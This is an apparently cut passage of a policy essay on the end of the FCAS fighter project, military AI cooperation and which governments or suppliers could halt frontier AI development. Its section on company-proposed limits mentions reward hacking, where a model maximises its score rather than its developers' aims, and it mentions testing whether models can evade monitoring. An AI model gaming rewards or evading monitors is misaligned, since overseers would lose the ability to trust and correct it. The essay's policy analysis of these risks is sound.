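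The two governments lost little money by stopping when they did. They had agreed on £120 million for the feasibility phase, and Britain left just as the phase that would have used most of the £1.54 billion was due to begin. The deputies mention no objection to weapons that might choose their own targets. France soon planned armed drones with Germany, and Britain and France continued some joint research so that their future aircraft could work together.

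### A fighter, its drones and a cloud

The French-German project took over the drone's English name, Future Combat Air System (FCAS). Spain joined as an equal partner in June 2019, according to Libertad Digital's *Alemania decidirá en marzo de 2027 a muy tardar* (2026). The three countries wanted to replace the French Rafale and the German and Spanish Eurofighters from about 2040. The Reuters report *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) gives the cost as €100 billion.

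FCAS centred on a crewed fighter. Drones called remote carriers would accompany it to scout or attack, and the combat cloud would connect them all. The partners divided the work into seven "pillars": the aircraft, its engine, the drones, the cloud, simulation, stealth and sensors. Each pillar had a lead company and a main partner. The senators Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret (2020) describe this structure in *Rapport d'information sur le système de combat aérien du futur (SCAF)* as an attempt to avoid the mistakes of the A400M, a European transport aircraft. Dassault was the lead contractor for France, Airbus Defence and Space for Germany and the electronics company Indra for Spain.

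The first contract, for a concept study, was worth €65 million, and the second, for the opening phase of work on a demonstrator, was worth €155 million. Together they came to about 0.2 percent of the estimated total cost of FCAS. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret thought this too little to stop a government from withdrawing. They wanted the partners to make FCAS "irreversible" by mid-2021 by signing one framework contract that would last until 2025 or 2026, instead of a series of contracts that each needed political approval.

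The partners did not get that far. In April 2025, the next phase had still not begun, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition d'Éric Trappier, PDG de Dassault Aviation* (2025). That phase was supposed to end with the first flight of a demonstrator, which the senators had expected in 2026. By June 2026 the partners had spent billions, according to a Deutsche Welle report relayed in UA.News' *Німеччина до березня 2027 року обере проєкт винищувача*, but their existing contracts were due to end that year. The senators had been right about how easily the governments could stop. But the MEADS partners paid for two more years of an air defence system that none of them fielded, which makes it harder to agree that a more binding contract would have been better.

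### Who would design the aircraft?

Dassault and Airbus argued for years about leadership and intellectual property. According to Up in the Sky's *Europese straaljager lijkt uiteen te vallen* (2026), they could not agree on how to divide the tasks, who would choose the suppliers or who would control the fighter's design.

Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret had recommended a "best athlete" rule, under which the company that had already proved it could do a job would lead it. For the fighter, this favoured Dassault, which had designed the Rafale. But the three countries were each to do a third of the work, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain, so dividing the fighter by country would give Airbus twice as much work as Dassault, even with Dassault leading. Dassault reportedly asked for 80 percent, while the German side held to the agreed equal shares, according to Portal Obronny's *Koniec programu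 FCAS. Francja ujawnia plany budowy następcy Rafale* (2026). According to a budget report from France's Assemblée nationale, FCAS could be built only if Dassault was clearly recognised as leader.

Intellectual property raised a similar problem. The senators distinguished between "background", the knowledge a company brings to a programme, and "foreground", the technology developed during it. They wanted companies to keep their background, and every country to have enough rights over the foreground to maintain and improve the aircraft for decades. But a new stealth coating or flight-control program usually builds on older ones. An air force may be unable to modify the new work without access to the old, but a company that grants access may be helping a competitor. France and Germany had agreed on general principles in December 2019, but the question was still unresolved when the senators reported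 in July 2020.

The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed one that could carry its future nuclear missile, the ASN4G, and operate from its next aircraft carrier (Defence24, *France buries FCAS and moves alone on Rafale’s successor*, 2026). A carrier fighter needs a stronger frame and undercarriage, and it must be small enough to fit on the ship. Germany has no carrier, so it would have paid for strength it didn't need and accepted a size limit for no benefit. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor since 2025, said his country did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a ship. In 2020 the French senators had expected the new fighter to take over Germany's own nuclear role in NATO, which is to carry American bombs. Germany has since ordered American F-35s for that task, which removed one of the few demanding requirements it shared with France.

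France had left a joint fighter project over similar disagreements in 1985. It withdrew from what became the Eurofighter because it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could also fly from carriers. France built the Rafale alone, and Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain built the Eurofighter together, so all five countries ended up with a fighter. The precedent probably made a second separation easier to accept, though a sixth-generation aircraft will cost far more.

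Merz had a more basic doubt and openly questioned whether developing a new crewed fighter still made sense for the German air force. IRIS, a French research institute, argues that outdated requirements were the most important reason for the failure. In its view, both countries' forces had kept specifications from 2017 or even 2014, although the wars in Ukraine and Iran had since shown how hard it was for existing fighters to get through modern air defences.

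This criticism of the aircraft is serious, but it does not explain the decision very well, because neither government had given up on fighters. France is now developing a crewed fighter by itself. By November 2026 Merz also wanted to start work on a sixth-generation combat aircraft with other partners "as quickly as possible", according to Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026). The quarrel over control was more likely decisive. The French requirements made it worse, because whoever led the design would decide how far to compromise the aircraft so that it could operate from a carrier.

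### June 2026, as told in three capitals

France and Germany had tried to settle the dispute at a ministerial meeting in Toulon in August 2025 but postponed the decision, according to the news report *Decision postponed again*. Mediation in the spring of 2026 also failed. Merz and Macron discussed FCAS at a summit in Montenegro in early June and concluded that they could not break the deadlock. On 8 June two German officials told Reuters that the leaders had agreed to scrap the fighter.

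The German government blamed the companies. Merz said in July that the project had failed "due to disagreements between industrial companies", according to Fakti's *Merz*. The same article cites a report by the news agency DPA that Merz himself proposed giving up the fighter. The government's summary, Bundesregierung's *Working together to build a secure Europe*, calls the project an "industrial failure". This wording spared both leaders blame, although they had set the conflicting requirements the companies were supposed to reconcile.

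Macron had launched the programme, and his office did not immediately respond when the news came out. The Star's *Franco-German defence cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (2026) reports that in July a French official said defence cooperation with Germany was bigger than FCAS, but admitted that it was "not a path where everything is necessarily aligned". News reports differ on who left. Lausson's *Successeur du Rafale* (2026), on a French news site, refers to Germany's withdrawal, while *Tyskland och Spanien förhandlar om stridsflyg*, in the Swedish Dagens PS, attributes France's exit to the leadership dispute. According to the German officials, two of the three partners jointly ended the programme.

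El Periódico's *España seguirá desarrollando una nube de combate en espera de un caza* (2026) reports that Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, called the end of the fighter project bad news, and that a Spanish air force general joked that at this rate Spain would have to look for an aircraft on Temu, the Chinese shopping site. Robles said there was no point in talking about investing more in European defence if something went wrong whenever a large and necessary programme came along.

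### What the combat cloud does

The cloud is a network for sharing information among fighters, drones, ships, radars, satellites and command posts. For example, a drone flying ahead of a fighter might detect an air defence radar and send its position over a secure link. Software would compare the report with data from other sensors, and the pilot would see the threat without switching on the fighter's own radar, which would give away the fighter's position. A ship or another drone might fire the missile.

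The network would collect more data than a pilot could read, so AI would have to sort it and suggest what matters. The drones would also need some ability to act on their own, especially if an enemy jammed their links. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret wanted AI to be a "cross-cutting pillar" of FCAS with the widest possible range of uses, and they ranked the cloud as high a priority as the aircraft and its engine. They also called for new international talks on lethal autonomous weapons to set clear legal rules. *Enlisement du projet SCAF*, a later written question by Clouet, a member of parliament, lists a "tactical cloud" with artificial intelligence among the things the partners had agreed to build.

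The cloud survived mainly because it does not depend on one aircraft. Indra was designing its part to work with a French fighter, a German-Spanish-Swedish one, or a ground vehicle. "What has been cancelled is the fighter, not the cloud," the company told El Periódico. Partners who build one airframe must agree on a single weight, shape and chief designer. They can connect different aircraft by agreeing only on how the machines will exchange and protect data, which depends little on whether a fighter must land on France's carrier.

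Separate fighters also make a common network more useful, since French and German pilots will still have to fight together. Four months before the decision, someone involved in the talks told Up in the Sky that Europe could manage with several aircraft but needed one cloud for all of them. The German aerospace industry was already promoting a similar "two-aircraft solution", which its association's director, Marie-Christine von Hahn, described as FCAS maturing.

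### Did the core really continue?

Shephard Media's *FCAS future fighter jet collapse* reports a German official as saying that the core of FCAS would continue as a "European system of systems". But Rinke's European source called the plan to keep the FCAS name for the remaining systems a "face-saving solution". Officials were looking for a way to let Macron give up the fighter without declaring the whole project over.

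The two governments put their plan in writing on 17 July, in the Bundesregierung's *Conclusion of the Franco-German Defence and Security Council* (2026). They promised to define a "European collaborative combat standard", so that fighters and drones from different countries could share information, and to explore "common technological solutions". In a separate item, they said they would examine a "European sovereign digital backbone" that might include AI and cloud products from both countries. The document gives no budget or completion date for either and does not mention FCAS or Spain.

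A common standard requires less joint development than a shared cloud. If France and Germany agree on data formats and encryption, each can write its own software, much as two telephone companies can connect calls without owning a network together. Merz said the two countries would develop the FCAS cloud further "in a different format", which could mean a common standard or a shared cloud.

Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, dismissed the cloud, telling French senators on 1 July that "a cloud is a cloud, and a cloud is water vapour", according to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback* (2026). He had reason to play it down, since his company's business is aircraft. Other joint work was also ending. On 28 July the French engine maker Safran announced the end of its joint company with Germany's MTU, which was to have supplied the fighter's engines. European Security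 (2026) reported the announcement and said that FCAS funding would stop permanently in September.

There is better evidence that work on the technology continued. The Spanish defence ministry did not ask Indra to stop work on its cloud. In October General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told parliament that France would keep what it had learned in FCAS about aircraft, drones, stealth, communications and the cloud. UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure* reports that France also expected to keep working with Germany and others on the cloud.

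The official account therefore describes the technology fairly but is too generous to the joint programme. In June the leaders said they were redirecting FCAS from hardware to software. By December they had published a plan for a common standard, but most of the money they had announced was going to national projects. This matters for anyone who hopes to limit military AI by cancelling weapons, because the partners ended the most expensive and visible part while each could continue the software at home, where its former partners are less able to see its work.

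### France builds alone

France moved first, beginning national work on the most urgent parts of the fighter in July. In October, outlines emerged of a programme called the Avion de Combat du Futur (ACF). The prototype phase is to start in 2027 and development of the operational aircraft in 2029. The prototype should fly in 2031 or 2032, according to Libertad Digital's *Francia toma decisiones tras la ruptura del FCAS* (2026). Bellanger wants the aircraft to fly conventional missions from 2040 so that it can carry the nuclear missile by 2050.

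Partners may join later, but France will set the requirements. India, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates have come up as candidates for various kinds of cooperation, but none has a firm agreement on the ACF.

Funding is the weak point of France's plan to build the ACF alone. France plans about €2.7 billion in budget authorisations for the aircraft, of which it might spend €570 million in 2027. Trappier says development could cost less than €50 billion. At €50 billion, France would pay around €17 billion more than an equal third of the FCAS estimate, which would have been about €33 billion. The comparison is rough, because the FCAS figure also covered drones and the cloud. Trappier told the senators that Dassault had the skills to build a new fighter but could not afford to.

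IRIS calls the idea that France can afford it "self-deception". France also wants a new aircraft carrier and a modernised nuclear force, and it has not yet bought all the Rafales it planned. Trappier's fallback is an improved Rafale, the F5, to which France has already committed about €3 billion. The F5 is meant to use more AI to process information and help pilots make tactical decisions. The French air force also plans to test a drone alongside a Rafale in 2028, according to Aviation Week's *France Broadens CCA Ambitions With 2028 Rafale Trial*, so France too is still pursuing the idea of a crewed fighter with autonomous companions.

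### Germany looks for new partners

Eight German companies, including Airbus, MTU and the sensor maker Hensoldt, feared losing their engineers and asked the government at the Berlin air show in June to keep paying for work on a sixth-generation fighter. With the FCAS contracts about to end, they warned that a gap in funding would cause an "irreversible" loss of expertise (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). The companies stood to gain from the funding, but the British scout vehicle had shown how quickly knowledge can disperse after a programme is cancelled.

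Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, has two ways to get a new fighter, with more F-35s as a stopgap. One is to join GCAP, which plans to have its aircraft in service by 2035. According to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026), Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered Germany a route into the programme on 8 October, and the German government agreed to explore it without committing itself. Italy suggested that Germany start as an observer, which would let it receive information without disturbing the schedule. Italy denied that this was meant to keep Germany out, according to El Español's *Italia reitera su apoyo a Alemania para que se integre* (2026).

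The other way is to start a new project with Sweden and Spain. Libertad Digital's *Funcionarios alemanes apuestan por crear un caza de sexta generación con Suecia* (2026) reported that internal German defence ministry papers recommended exploring this. The officials thought the three countries had more similar needs. They also doubted that German companies could work as equals with Britain's BAE Systems in a programme that had already divided up much of its work. Satam's *German Airbus Workers and Lawmakers Push Back Against Joining GCAP* (2026) reported that Airbus employee representatives raised the same objection in November. But a fighter developed with Sweden would not be ready before 2040, and Deutsche Welle put the cost of a new fighter at €80 billion or more.

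Germany would thus have to choose between getting an aircraft sooner and having more say in its design. It left one partnership because it could not agree on who would lead, and if it joined GCAP it would have to accept that other countries already lead. Pistorius also has to consider whether German participation would delay the other three countries. He expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026).

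### Spain waits for Berlin

Spain was formally an equal partner with France and Germany in FCAS and had committed €700 million. The three countries had planned to invest €8 billion in 2027 to develop the fighter, but that investment fell into doubt when France and Germany ended the project. RTVE's *España apuesta por buscar alternativas para el proyecto de cazas europeos* (2026) describes Spain as looking for alternatives to the project they had closed. Spain's equal share gave it a third of the work but no way to keep the other two together. A veto over ending the programme would not have helped much, because Spain could not have built the aircraft without the companies that were quarrelling.

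Spain's loss was smaller because it kept the cloud, the part of FCAS in which its industry had most to offer. Indra had a large role in the cloud and was also developing its own product, Nimbus. Spain still has no new fighter. According to a *La Vanguardia* report cited by Dagens PS, the government does not want the F-35 for this purpose because it is aiming for full strategic independence in the air.

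In November the president of Airbus in Spain, Francisco Javier Sánchez Segura, said the company was working with the defence ministry on a new fighter for the early 2040s. He wanted Spain to have at least as large a role in it as in the Eurofighter, but acknowledged that a project of this size needed several countries, according to El Español's *Airbus revela que trabaja con Defensa en un nuevo proyecto de caza* (2026). Spain and Germany were negotiating over such an aircraft, with Saab as a possible third partner, but the Spanish government could not present a large industrial project just before the election on 29 November.

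Libertad Digital expects Spain to join whatever programme Germany chooses, since Airbus is the main aircraft company in both countries. That would be simple if Germany chose to work with Sweden, because the German officials who favour that option also want Spain included. If Germany chooses GCAP, Spain will have to ask for its own place. By mid-November the GCAP countries had publicly welcomed Germany, but El Español found no official communication about Spain.

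## Which governments could stop which AI projects

Which government could stop an AI project depends on who develops it and who pays for it. France and Germany could drop their fighter because governments were paying for it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the most capable AI models mainly with private money, so a government cannot end that work by cutting a budget.

| Who develops the AI | Main lever | Who holds it | What remains after a stop |
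|---|---|---|---|
| A state, alone or with allies | Budget | Each country's ministers and legislature | Trained models, code and data, with every partner that had copies |
| A company that sells it to a state | Contract termination | The department that buys it | The company's model and its other customers |
| A company, on its own account | Licence or blocking order; export controls | The company's home government; countries that supply its chips | Models already trained, and the staff and chips to train more |

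A government that pauses a fighter jet project has to keep paying for tooling if it wants to resume. A trained AI model is much easier to keep, because it consists mainly of numbers, called weights, stored in files. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A government could end an AI project and restart it from a copy years later, and its allies would struggle to find out whether a copy existed. Staff are harder to keep than the model. When the British-American scout vehicle project ended, its engineers moved to other work, but AI researchers could move to a company doing the same work.

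### AI that states develop themselves

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to bring the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data together on one platform and train AI models there for research. Trump could revoke the order and Congress could withhold the money, but allied governments have no vote in either decision. The department also works with private AI companies on the mission, and those companies would keep their own models if it ended.

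The European Union plans to build large computing centres, called AI gigafactories, with public and private money. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that there would be seven, for about €30 billion, or about €4.3 billion each, according to the news agency Xinhua. A funder could delay a centre by withholding its share, which would cost least before anyone ordered the chips. But cancelling a gigafactory would reduce Europe's compute without ending any particular AI project. Researchers can use the same machines to study proteins or to train a frontier model, so governments that wanted to stop only frontier training would need rules on how the machines are used as well as control of the funding.

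### AUKUS and its AI trials

The closest thing to a joint weapons programme in military AI is Pillar II of AUKUS, under which Australia, Britain and the United States together develop military technology other than submarines, including AI. Under Pillar I, Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

So far the AI work has mostly been trials. In July 2025 the partners ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. The algorithms analysed data from the three countries' sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. During the same exercise, they used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to detect and delay a simulated amphibious landing. In March 2026 the partners tested drones and shared data between their systems on Salisbury Plain in England.

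On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project". The partners will develop payloads, such as sensors and weapons, that fit all three countries' uncrewed undersea vehicles, and they expect the first to enter service in 2027, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* calls the payloads AI-enabled and warns that they bring new risks of escalation. But the project description in the UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) covers sensors, navigation and weapons and does not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the earlier AI work the vehicles will use.

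The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* records a long-standing complaint that Pillar II was a "solution in search of a problem", with eight priority areas and too few results. The signature project partly addresses that complaint. In October, however, the governments had not said publicly what would follow it, according to Shephard's *Five years on*. Bryce Barros warned in December, in ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), that successful experiments do not by themselves equip the armed forces.

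An AUKUS partner could stop fairly easily for now. In the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026), David Nockels, the official in charge of Pillar II in Australia, said that Australia pays for its part from its ordinary defence investment budget. He thought it unlikely that any contract would be exclusively for a signature project. Each country will first develop its own payloads, which the others can buy, and the three will develop payloads jointly later.

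If Australia dropped an AI payload in the first stage, it would have to settle with its own suppliers, while Britain and the United States could carry on with theirs. Because the contracts are separate, no country would face an exit bill like the one in MEADS, where the partners shared contracts, and one country's withdrawal would stop very little. Ending the AI work altogether would take a budget decision by each of the three governments, and each might still have the algorithms from the trials. Once joint development begins, each partner will depend more on the others' money, and a departure will do more damage.

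The three governments have also given up some of their power to stop technology from moving between them. Since 2024 companies and researchers have been able to send most military technology from one AUKUS country to another without a permit. Nockels said that about 620 Australian organisations had registered to use the exemption and given notice of nearly 2,500 transfers. Technologies on an exclusion list still require permits, and a government that wanted to hold back a dangerous AI system could try to add it to the list, but the partners are working to shorten the list.

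Britain and the United States also work together on AI outside AUKUS. In September 2026 they announced a partnership on AI and autonomy between the Pentagon's AI office and Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The taskforce reports directly to the head of the British armed forces, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. If Australia persuaded both countries to stop AI work under AUKUS, they could continue it without Australia through this partnership.

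### Models that states buy

Governments also buy access to models that companies sell to everyone. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The US government can usually end a federal contract whenever it sees fit, provided it pays for finished work and reasonable closing costs. That bill is likely to be small for a model subscription, because there is no partly built equipment to pay for.

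A government that stops buying an AI model does little to prevent its developer from improving it or others from using it. In February 2025 Australia banned the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government devices, and Taiwan and several South Korean ministries imposed similar restrictions. They could do this within days because they controlled their own computers. DeepSeek continued to develop models, and because it had published its models' weights, anyone could still run them without dealing with the company.

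Allies would have more influence if they bought AI on common terms. They could, for instance, refuse any model whose developer had not let independent experts test it. But a large AI company has many other customers, and a government that cancels a contract has to replace the tool its staff relied on. Ending contracts therefore does little to stop AI development, though it works well for a state that only wants to stop using AI itself.

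### American companies and American law

The United States has the most direct power over frontier AI because most of the leading companies have their headquarters there. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump replied two days later that strong regulation would drive the companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

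On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized his terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. An auditor may find that a company's controls have failed, but none of the four layers gives anyone outside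 the company the power to stop the work.

Congress could give the US government the power to block dangerous AI models. By early December, its members had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would grant this power and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ in what the government could stop and when.

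Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A company that failed to get one would still have the model, and might be able to use it internally to help build the next one unless the licensing conditions prohibited this.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. That version allowed the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reported. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

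The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much compute and other inputs go into new models. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, the limits on growth would begin around September 2028.

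Other members of Congress have proposed narrower or more drastic measures. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Trump could veto it. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so a bill would need many Republican votes. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer.

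Trump's opposition rests mainly on competition with China. If the United States alone stopped its companies, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and the world might end up with equally dangerous models under a government it trusted less. Supporters of a halting power can reply that a president who had it could wait to use it until a model was plainly dangerous, or offer to use it if China did the same. Without it, an American president who agreed on a joint pause would have to ask the companies to cooperate or wait for Congress to act.

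### Britain's proposed compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the compact's four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

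None of the four requires anyone to stop developing AI. The first comes closest, since a government could use it to argue that a company must not build a system people cannot control. But the compact is still a proposal, and the leaders are not due to meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act.

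His evidence came from a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but was "highly uncertain" about this.

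The institute gives Britain expertise to offer its allies. Its annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But testing a model does not give Britain the power to stop it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British licensing law could cover some frontier work, though the company's American owner could move that work elsewhere. Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. A LabourList contributor complained in December 2025 that the government had still not introduced a bill (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025).

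### Limits that the companies propose

While governments argued about who should have the power to stop AI, companies began to argue about the point at which development should stop. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI set out the principle that AI should not become too much more capable than people and that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each threshold.

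Pachocki's proposed yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then for a text of *N* tokens

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*, and perplexity = *e* to the power of the loss.

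A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is a better limit than compute in one respect, because it can reflect gains from better methods that a compute ceiling misses. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal capacity in a comment that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

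Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss alone is a poor limit. After pretraining, companies train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. This can make the model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

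The article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, includes some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

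If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have broken the limit, while o3, which scored 12 points higher, would have complied. OpenAI gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed.

Kaplan also objected that companies could manipulate the number once it became a target, and that they might respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want, so the limit could encourage the kind of training most likely to produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

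These objections count heavily against a limit based on loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed using perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Loss can also serve as an early warning, since Kaplan agrees that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, whereas a capability test needs a trained model. He would combine capability tests with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and external auditors working inside the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor.

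A more basic problem for both companies is that outsiders cannot easily check their efforts to slow down. Reuters noted that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. Both companies have also slowed down alone. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to continue.

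A government could remedy some of this by making a limit binding, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. The government evaluators whom the draft would place inside the companies could then check compliance. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for rules that would also bind their competitors, and for most of those competitors that means American rules.

### Could allies act without the United States?

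Some people have suggested that other countries should not wait for the United States to act. The LabourList article argued that Britain was well placed to lead talks on an international ban on developing superintelligence. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Amadori and colleagues in November 2025, went further. It proposed a coalition of countries other than the United States and China that would use trade and other pressure to deter anyone from building superintelligence, and would grow stronger as more countries joined.

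Such a coalition would have bargaining power because American companies cannot make their chips without its likely members. Nvidia, an American company, designs many AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals for this process and much of the other equipment. The finished processors also need stacks of fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea.

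Since a manufacturer needs all of these, one determined supplier could hold up production. Some suppliers' governments would see sooner than others whether a refusal was working. If Taiwan or South Korea stopped exports, American companies would run short of new chips within months. If the Netherlands stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it had, but those would eventually need Dutch parts and servicing.

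Governments have used these powers before. The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and in 2023 it and Japan restricted further equipment. But a government that restricts a product its country monopolizes gives customers a reason to find or develop alternatives. In July 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened controls on three chip materials for South Korea. The controls alarmed South Korean manufacturers and led them to look for other suppliers and make more of the materials at home.

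Restricting chip supplies to the United States might work even if the coalition could not stop American AI by itself. AI companies plan to have many more chips next year than they have now, and a credible threat to that growth might persuade an American president to negotiate. The coalition could promise to lift the restrictions as soon as the United States accepted common limits. Several American AI executives say they want the kind of restraint the suppliers would be asking for.

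However, companies already own many chips, which they could keep running under an embargo. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second and achieving 40 percent of that in practice, would complete 10²⁶ calculations in about 29 days. Companies need additional chips for experiments and for serving customers, and an embargo would make them choose among these uses. But they could still train another model on the same scale, and they would keep improving their methods.

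The United States could also retaliate, and its place in the supply chain is at least as strong. ASML relies on a light source from California, and TSMC's factories use American equipment and design software. The United States already claims the right under its export rules to control some foreign products made with American technology. TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's leverage weakens as production there grows. Smuggling would weaken an embargo further. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China through a company called Megaspeed despite American controls. Huang said he had not known about the diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

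These governments also rely on the United States for security, which matters even more. Taiwan counts on American help against China, South Korea and Japan host American troops, and the Netherlands depends on the United States through NATO. Taiwan could do the most immediate damage to American AI, but it would also take the greatest risk. To act, its government would have to believe that superintelligence was a nearer danger than a Chinese attack.

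Allies can do more within their own borders. They can decline to fund frontier models in the gigafactories and set conditions for the models they buy. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the European market. A company has a reason to comply because the market is large, but it could give up European sales and continue training in the United States.

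Without the United States, allies could probably slow the growth of frontier AI, at great risk to themselves, but they could not stop the companies from using what they already have. The chip suppliers' governments would do better to offer to help enforce a joint limit than to threaten an embargo. The Netherlands and Japan had US support when they restricted sales to China in 2023. If they applied the same controls to American companies, they would need other allies willing to share the consequences.

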